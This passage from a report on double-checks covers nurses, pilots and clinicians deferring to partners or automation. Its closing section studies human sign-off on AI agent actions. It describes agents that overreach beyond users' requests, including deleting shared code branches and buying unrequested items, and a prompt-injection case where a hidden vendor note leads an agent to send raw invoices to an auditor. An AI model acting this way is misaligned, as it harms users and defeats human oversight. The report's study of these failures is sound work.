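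Neither person in a pair put in less effort than someone working alone when the second couldn't see the first's ratings. But the second person checked far less when they could see the ratings and the first person was highly reliable. They didn't use the time saved to work harder on their own separate task. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

Cymek then removed the competing tasks in two experiments published in 2024. Participants searched 320 blurred images, designed to resemble mammograms, for a hidden letter E. They had to move a small window over each image to sharpen the area under it, which let the computer record where they looked and for how long.

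In the first experiment, second inspectors saw nothing of the first inspection. In the second, they saw marks that Cymek had scripted and presented as their partner's. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the images. In the last quarter, the imaginary partner missed all nine letters.

| Share of letters found | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
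| First result hidden | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| First result shown (last quarter only) | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

Pairs clearly did better than individuals in both experiments, while the differences among individuals could be due to chance. With results hidden, pairs found almost exactly the share of letters that the multiplication formula predicts from their members' detection rates (73%). The pairs of nurses in the 2026 trial found far fewer errors than the formula predicted for them. One reason for the difference may be that every letter was possible to see. Several participants found each one, so a miss probably depended more on where a person happened to look than on how hard the letter was to find.

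Seeing the first inspector's result had a modest effect on effort. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. First inspectors may have taken extra care because they knew that a partner would see their marks (*p* = 0.07 compared with working alone). If so, having a colleague see one's work has some of the same effect as individual feedback.

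Cymek suspects that people rely more on a partner when they have other things to do. That would explain why seeing the first result reduced effort so much more in the 2022 experiment, but the experiments also differed in other ways. It is also unclear why people who couldn't see their partner's results put in less effort when they worked simultaneously but not when they worked in sequence.

In a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, which Cymek describes, people spent less time checking a document and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not if the earlier reviewer was less reliable.

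In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) expected people looking for flaws in ultrasound images of a metal component to check less carefully after a colleague with a strong reputation. Bertović reports that second inspectors did better when told the first was very experienced, although Cymek's later summary reports no difference in flaws found. The supposed expert had found only 66% of the flaws, and participants could see what had been missed. Seeing the partner's work seems to have influenced them more than the partner's reputation did.

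None of the nine studies in the review by McMullan and colleagues favored pairs. The three on chemical manufacturing probably include some of the Berlin control-room experiments, so the review isn't fully separate evidence. The sequential experiments did find an advantage for pairs, so a new count that included them would no longer be unanimous.

### Can adding people make a system less reliable?

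After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear plants. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the plants less secure. One of his reasons was social loafing, which he called "social shirking". Unlike spare machine parts, guards are aware of each other, and each may leave the work to the rest.

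*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) gives the numbers behind Sagan's example. One guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with a milder assumption, that the reduction is 15% of the current level. The table assumes that the guards fail independently, so the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances of failure.

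| Guards | Each guard, Sagan's assumption | All guards together, Sagan's assumption | All guards together, Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a large team would fail, but a double-check adds only one person. Even with Sagan's pessimistic figures, a second guard raises the success rate from 75% to 84%. Without shirking, two guards would reach 94%, so shirking removes about half of the gain. Shirking was similar in the 2016 experiment, where having a partner lowered each person's checking rate from 78% to 59%.

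The argument is therefore a better reason not to add a third or fourth check than to remove the second. Bunn also points out that there was no public data on how strongly guards affect each other, and that adding guards can make each one more likely to stay, because guards who expect to lose a fight may run away.

One of Sagan's two other reasons was that an added component can create a new way for everything to fail. A third engine on an aircraft, for example, adds another chance of a fire that destroys the other two. A hospital equivalent might be an experienced second nurse who talks a newer colleague out of a correct suspicion, as happened in the sepsis simulation.

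People may also take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stopped a rubber seal and its backup from working. Four managers at the company that made the booster rocket had wanted to postpone the launch, but they changed their minds after a NASA official told them the second seal would hold if the first failed. Other accounts put more weight on schedule pressure or on NASA's gradual acceptance of risk.

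In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated these arguments on a computer and found that shirking made extra guards less useful but didn't by itself make security worse. Security declined when hiring more guards let in more infiltrators, and shirking then added to the damage. The simulation has no data from real guards, so it shows only what follows from its assumptions.

Real-world failures that many checkers missed are hard to interpret. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the craft, and Norman suspects that they missed the problem partly because there were so many of them. He may be right, but we can't tell from the crash whether ten reviewers would have found it.

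### How far students resemble nurses and pilots

A student who skips a check in an experiment loses nothing, but a nurse who skips one could injure a patient and lose their job, and a pilot could die. Professionals have much stronger reasons to stay careful, so the drop at work may be smaller than a quarter.

Other differences suggest that loafing could be greater at work than in the laboratory. Cymek notes that people may feel more closely watched in a laboratory, which could reduce loafing there. The students also had less than an hour to learn that the system was reliable. A nurse may double-check medicines for years and rarely find an error, and so has far more opportunity to conclude that the check is unnecessary.

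Nurses and pilots are more like the participants in the control room than those searching for letters, because they have other work to do when they check. A nurse may have to leave another patient to check a syringe, and a pilot may be talking to air traffic control while monitoring the autopilot.

Loafing also depends on the task. One diligent person could have checked everything in the control room without a partner's help, whereas nobody found everything in the letter search, so each person could expect to add something. Cymek cites older research in which people loafed more on easy tasks and when their contribution only duplicated someone else's. By that reasoning, comparing a label with an order should lead to more loafing than judging whether a treatment suits the patient. The pilot monitoring has a separate job from the pilot flying, which may reduce loafing, but none of the Berlin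 experiments tested that kind of division.

Nurses and pilots usually know something about their partners, whereas the students worked with strangers. The studies of partner reliability suggest that a nurse will check a trusted colleague's work less closely than a new colleague's. This saves time when the trust is justified, but it makes the colleague's rare mistakes more likely to be missed.

The Berlin results are worth taking seriously mainly because real nurses showed a similar pattern in the 2026 trial. The nurses' overall loss of effort was smaller, though, and they still found more errors in pairs.

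### Habit and authority on the ward

Hospital studies describe similar problems but can't separate them as clearly. For *Double checking medicines*, Armitage reviewed 991 drug error reports and interviewed 40 health professionals at a hospital in northern England. The 34 who talked at length about double-checking thought staff did it inconsistently. Their explanations fell into four groups: deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic checking and lack of time.

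The interviews show that staff recognize these problems, but not how many errors they miss because of each one. The error reports could have helped, since some errors had occurred despite a double-check. But the hospital doesn't appear to have investigated how those checks failed.

People who repeat a spoken check many times under pressure may believe they are concentrating when they are paying only superficial attention. Toft and Mascie-Taylor called this automatic checking "involuntary automaticity" in a 2005 paper. Unlike social loafing, it can happen to someone checking alone.

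*Involuntary automaticity* (Toft and Gooderham, 2009) summarizes the case behind the idea. A radiotherapy patient needed a wedge, a device that weakens part of the radiation beam, but the database that controlled the machine didn't include it. Twelve radiographers treated the patient in changing pairs, using a spoken double-check. At 14 of the 15 treatments, both radiographers missed that the screen read "OUT" when it should have read "IN". The patient received 2.5 times the prescribed total dose.

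If each pair had even a 20% chance of noticing the error, 14 misses in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, which suggests the check was very weak for this error. But the case became known because so many people missed the problem, and a similar error caught by the first pair would have attracted little attention. The case also can't show that working in pairs made the radiographers less careful, because one person repeating the same routine might have missed the word just as often.

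More effort or individual feedback may do little to change a habit that people don't notice in themselves. Toft and Gooderham therefore put the responsibility on managers, who control workload and time pressure. They argue that staff who warn their managers about these conditions could cite the warning in their defense if a patient is later harmed.

Deference is harder to measure because, as with captains and first officers, an observer can't tell whether a second checker who says nothing missed the error or noticed it and didn't speak up. A ward could find out by having the second nurse write down any concerns before speaking to the first, then comparing the notes with what the nurse said aloud.

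Hiding the first checker's name would remove the second checker's reason to defer. Patient Safety Solutions, in its *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, doubts that this would work in most hospitals, because so few people are on duty at once that the second checker would usually know who the first one was.

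## Do checkers defer to automated recommendations?

People often follow a computer's recommendation when it is wrong, and a second person does not reliably stop them. In a simulated flight task, pairs of students made this mistake about as often as students working alone. But a computer that is usually right can lower the total number of errors, even if people trust it too readily.

### Omission and commission errors

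Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. The first is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose an engine is losing oil pressure and the cockpit's warning system stays silent. The gauge shows the pressure falling, but the pilots don't look at it because they expect a warning if anything goes wrong.

A commission error means following a machine's wrong advice, as when pilots respond to a false fire warning by shutting down the engine without checking their other instruments.

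Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of error in 80 students, half of whom had a computer aid, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student completed eight simulated flights, each lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone.

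The aid announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, silent on six, and wrong on six.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with aid | Average correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a right prompt | 88 | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
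| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 (35%) | 6.0 (100%) |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka doesn't report the 6.0, but it can be calculated from the other averages. The figures for silent events make participants look slightly better at noticing them than they were, because the researchers counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event.

Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. The aid also made six wrong recommendations. Students using it followed 65% of these, although the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

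According to the 1999 abstract, students without the aid did better, but this is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students made about 11 errors with the aid and about 16 without it. The aid prevented about 11 errors and caused about six.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its recommendations were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it doesn't explain why they relied on it. Those who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This resembles social loafing with a computer as the partner, although a correlation among 39 students can't show that the feeling caused the errors.

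### The engine fire that wasn't there

Airline pilots, who have far more training and more to lose than these students, made similar errors. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published an experiment with pilots used to highly automated cockpits. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

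Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing several indicators that confirmed the fire, and used them to justify shutting down the engine (Mosier, 2009, *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*). An investigator who relied on their accounts would have concluded that they had cross-checked the warning.

The false warning shows how pilots responded to a faulty aid, but not how they would have performed without one. In another study, cited by Aviation Today, three-quarters of the crews whose checklist automatically sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine by mistake, compared with a quarter of those who used a paper checklist. Electronic checklists can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them.

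Making people more accountable for their performance had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues tried it with some pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable verified the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this link emerged only in a later search of the data, and it may simply mean that careful pilots feel more responsible. In the Berlin experiments, expecting individual feedback made people check more.

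### Two people watching one computer

If one person trusts the computer too much, a colleague might notice. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" operated the joystick and buttons. The "co-pilot" watched the same display while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both that they were responsible for monitoring. Over four flights, the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations.

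On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations (54%). A second person made no significant difference to either.

This rules out a large benefit from the second person, but not a small one. If the two members of a pair had missed events independently, pairs would have missed about 1.5 fewer of the six than people working alone. Judging by the spread of the scores, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference that large. It had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one event, so it could easily have overlooked a difference of half an event.

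The likely reason is that both people depended on the same aid, so when it gave no alert, neither had a prompt to look at the gauge. In ISMP's terms, this is an exogenous error. The co-pilot also had other work, as nurses and real co-pilots do, and might have caught more errors without that work.

The experiment also tested three kinds of instruction. One group was told they could verify the aid's recommendations, and another was told they must. A third was told they must verify them and was also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

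| Instruction | Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the first group. Simply ordering people to verify had no clear effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation on the screen. Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong recommendations. None of the instructions reduced omission errors. A recommendation shows people when to check and which gauge to look at, but they have no such cue when the system doesn't make one.

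NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots, who also made these errors in crews of two. But no pilots flew alone in that study, so only the student experiment compares crews with individuals. Professional crews practice working together and might gain more from a second person than students do.

### Inspecting after a robot

A machine can also do the first check and a person the second. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek and colleagues asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The students viewed the images through a small movable window, as in Cymek's letter-search experiments.

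About half the students worked alone. The others inspected boards after a robot arm called Panda, which appeared to photograph each board and mark the defects. The researchers had scripted the marks. Panda marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five in the last quarter. Students working with Panda found an average of 3.3 of those five defects (66%), while students working alone found 4.2 (85%).

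The two groups searched for about the same time and uncovered almost all of each board. Both reported putting in a lot of effort and feeling responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. If so, a record of where people looked and for how long cannot prove that they checked carefully.

The evidence for the difference is weaker than the published *p*-value of 0.029 suggests. That value matches a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.07. The researchers also expected students to search less, but that did not happen.

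The robot and the student together still found far more defects than a student alone, about 94 of the 96 compared with about 77. Panda marked 91 and the student found another 3.3, so the total of 94 assumes that the student left the correct marks in place. If students with the robot had been as attentive as those without it, the total would have been about 95.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

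Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

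More recent trials have tested doctors who use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* covers 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In mid-2025, they diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and the group given advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, the second group's score on them was about 62%.

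The course evidently did not fully prevent these doctors from deferring to wrong recommendations, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without advice, so it can't show how many of the doctors who agreed with a wrong recommendation would have made the same mistake on their own.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares clinicians' accuracy with and without AI advice. When the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time on their own and 53% of the time with its advice. On the same cases, they were right 62% of the time if the system withheld advice when it was uncertain. Withholding advice removed nearly all of this drop in accuracy, but it also led clinicians to miss more diagnoses.

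The loss of ten percentage points is much smaller than the gap in the mammogram experiment. This may be partly because that experiment compared correct advice with incorrect advice, so its gap includes the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of incorrect advice.

How often people agree with a wrong AI can overstate automation bias, because some of them would have been wrong without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 (78%). In 81 of those 93 cases, they had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong with its help. Pathologists also corrected 477 of their own wrong diagnoses when they had AI help.

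Following the AI does not always improve accuracy. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. They switched to the AI's side of that line in 67 of 560 assessments, and 29 of those switches were right and 38 were wrong. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

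Experience gives some protection against bad automated advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and much of that benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased. The doctors who benefit most from good advice may also be the least able to recognize bad advice.

### A machine or a colleague?

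People may defer to any confident source, whether machine or person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave doctors advice written by humans but labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried.

Radiologists may scrutinize a machine's reading more closely than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either AI software or another radiologist. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader overturned it were about twice as high if it came from the AI.

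Second readers knew who had done the first reading in half the cases. They corrected 19.1% of readings when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. A hospital that hides the first checker's identity to reduce deference to senior colleagues might therefore lose some useful skepticism toward software.

The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Radiologists rejected 63% of its false alarms about large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. On 13 occasions, they also dismissed a cancer that the AI had marked correctly. Final decisions were less accurate after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a radiologist's (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms and second readers didn't reject enough of them.

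### When deferring makes sense

Relying on a machine that is usually right can be rational, because checking takes time and a person who overrules it will often be wrong. The students with the flight aid made fewer errors in total even though they followed most of its bad advice.

Their results show roughly how reliable such an aid has to be to prevent more errors than it causes. Each correct prompt prevented an average of 0.13 errors, and each missing or wrong prompt caused an average of 0.52. The table applies these rates to aids of different quality, assuming people rely on all of them equally.

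| Failures per 100 events | Errors prevented | Errors caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 3 | 9 fewer errors |
| 12 (the actual aid) | 11 | 6 | 5 fewer errors |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | No change |
| 40 | 8 | 21 | 13 more errors |

Deference therefore lowered total errors when the aid failed on fewer than about one event in five. People would probably trust a much worse aid less, which would make the effect in the last row smaller.

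The break-even point also depends on how well people perform without help, since a skilled person has less to gain from an aid. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), unaided doctors chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of complex cases, so even a mediocre aid might improve on that.

Whether a checker should defer depends partly on who is usually right when the person and the machine disagree. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in 560 of 838 disagreements with junior residents (67%), but in only 174 of 319 with consultants (55%). Always deferring to the AI would have corrected 560 errors and introduced 278 among the juniors, and corrected 174 and introduced 145 among the consultants.

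In other settings, deferring to the AI would be a mistake. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* looked at X-rays of children with brittle bones. Most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times, and they were right 76 of those times. A single radiologist who disagrees with the AI shouldn't expect to be right as often, because these were majority judgments.

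Total errors can also fall while one kind of error rises. If the consultants in Singapore had always deferred, they would have missed 91 fewer cancers but raised 62 more false alarms. At least one in nine of the readings in that study involved a cancer, but in ordinary screening well under 1% of women have cancer, so the extra false alarms would far outnumber the extra cancers found.

For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a machine can replace a check. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* reports that recent pill-recognition software is more than 98% accurate, and that pharmacies' error rates can exceed 1%. If 1% of bottles contain the wrong pill, software that approved every bottle would be 99% accurate and catch no errors. A pharmacist deciding whether to rely on pill-recognition software needs to know what share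 of the wrong bottles it detects.

Whether pilots should check a warning also depends on how much effort checking takes. Suppose that ignoring a real engine fire is 100 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine. A pilot who can't check should then obey the warning even if only one in 50 is real. But the pilots in the simulator had five other indicators, and looking at them would have been a small burden compared with losing an engine. Even if their trust in the warning was reasonable, it didn't justify skipping the check.

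Deference is hardest to defend when the person is there to catch the machine's errors. Someone who always agrees with a machine that is right 98% of the time will also be right 98% of the time, but will add nothing. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists departed from the AI in only 27 of the 120 cases where it was wrong, so they could have corrected at most 23% of its errors. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* shows the same combination of better results and weak checking. AI help raised readers' scores from 68.9% to 90.0%, on a scale where guessing would score 50%, but readers agreed with the AI on 70% of the abnormalities it missed and about three-quarters of its false alarms.

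If doctors defer to the software, they may do no better than the software alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the doctors and the AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone. The good results of the Swedish mammography trial don't show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught.

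## What the findings predict for human sign-off on AI actions

An AI agent carries out tasks for a person, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Many agents pause for a person's approval before such an action. The approver has much the same job as the second nurse, except that a machine did the first nurse's work. In a 2026 experiment with 1,053 people, approvers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands researchers had planted. In two smaller experiments, where unwanted actions were far more common, people refused between a third and three-quarters of them, depending on how approval was requested.

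### How sign-off works

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel copies of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. To catch this, an approver has to understand what the command would delete and notice that it may go further than the request.

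According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point turned off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking by default on most of its paid plans. An automated check, called a classifier, now decides whether riskier actions go ahead.

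### Five predictions

The findings from hospitals, cockpits and laboratories suggest what to expect when people approve an AI agent's actions. Researchers have tested only some of these predictions.

| Prediction | Where it comes from | Evidence from AI agents so far |
|---|---|---|
| Approval counts are a poor guide to how many harmful actions people catch | Signatures in hospitals didn't show whether anyone had checked carefully | Supported |
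| An agent's own summary makes its errors harder to notice | Pairs who checked independently did better than pairs who collaborated | Untested on people who approve actions |
| People catch mismatches more often than errors of judgment | Nurses found many mismatches but none of the inappropriate chemotherapy orders | Weak support |
| A second approver who sees the first approval adds little | Some second inspectors searched less after seeing a reliable partner's results | Untested |
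| Reviews that people choose to make work better than reviews of everything | Sydney nurses' optional double-checks went with fewer errors | One indirect test points the other way |

### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful, and an approver lets every harmless action through. An approver who catches all 20 approves 98% of the actions, one who catches 12 approves 98.8%, and one who never looks approves 100%. Real users also refuse harmless actions because they have changed their minds, and those refusals can easily hide a difference of two percentage points.

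Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier post. The company thinks this suggests that many users approve prompts without reading them. It may be right, but perfectly careful users would also approve 97% if only 3% of the prompts deserved a refusal.

Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. The 1,053 participants were paid professional testers who knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (14%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

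The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. But a test with one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones is closer to real work than an experiment in which half the requests are malicious.

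Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This isn't a detection rate, because a user may reject a safe plan in favor of a different design.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison between checked and unchecked doses in Sydney has the same weakness.

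### Approving every action or setting rules in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day that included email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's goals and 7 were "overreach", meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant offered to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages, and permanently delete an old work timesheet.

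One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For another group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group set rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Set own rules |
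|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions shown | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Approved when shown | 96 (40.3%) | 142 (46.1%) | 133 (66.8%) |
| Share of all overreach that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the overreach. Nearly a third of those approvals were for one fairly harmless action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. Without it, the rate falls to 32%. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant who allowed $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it, even though the task didn't mention it. The figure therefore measures how often people let an agent exceed its instructions rather than how often they miss something harmful.

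Asking people less often didn't make them more careful. Those who saw 10 requests approved slightly more of the overreach than those who saw 18, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This result doesn't support ISMP's case for fewer, more careful checks, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because 18 requests in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

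The participants who set their own rules mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison is slightly unfair to this group, because anyone who chose "never" had already blocked some actions they would probably have refused. But 60.4% of all the overreach in this group still went ahead, so this explains only part of the gap. After adjusting for the action and the order, Yan estimates that the rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than asking for approval of every action did (confidence interval 8 to 32 points).

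Some participants approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, they had said how the assistant should handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" for an action but later set a rule of "ask" for its category. Participants approved 24 of those 56 actions.

This result is only indirect evidence against the prediction that reviews work better when people choose them. A nurse in Sydney who asked for an optional double-check was probably unsure about that dose. Yan's participants chose to review a whole category before they had a reason to doubt anything in it. A closer test would let approvers ask for help with a specific action.

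The participants had nothing real at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for only the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended. The results for the randomly assigned participants alone were similar.

### Checks that miss the point

An approver can try hard and still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and sometimes had a "silent" fault that the tests didn't catch. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, then let them decide when the code was ready to hand over.

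They fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

On one task, the agent had to total a club member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not have exposed the fault.

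Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases. They ran a test that could have revealed the fault in only 35, and in five of those they saw the evidence but didn't realize what it meant. A manager who counted how often people tested the code would have had the same problem as a hospital that counts signatures.

Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did. Agents let people produce code they couldn't have written themselves, so the approver may lack the knowledge to check it.

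Participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions performed. This fits the Berlin experiments, in which people checked more carefully when they expected individual feedback. But everyone received the results, so practice could also explain the improvement.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults on the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

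### Harmless steps that add up to a harmful one

Some harmful actions look fine on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some supplier invoices. A malicious instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The approver would have to know where the contents came from to refuse.

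The researchers tested four types of display for such requests with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one type and made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
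| As above, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same information, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the consequence, with a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," seemed to help further. The adjusted gain from this arrangement was 7.9 percentage points, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point gain to a 3.8-point loss.

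The experiment partly tests whether people catch mismatches more often than errors of judgment. With the two fullest displays, people approved 21% of harmful requests whose problem was visible in the request itself (17 of 80) and 32% of those whose problem depended on earlier steps (51 of 160). The difference is in the predicted direction, but it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07, before accounting for each person making several decisions). The two kinds of request also don't quite match the distinction Pfeiffer and colleagues drew between comparing and judging, because both broke an explicit instruction.

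Anthropic's classifier also makes more errors when a decision requires judgment. In an early test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

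### The agent's own account

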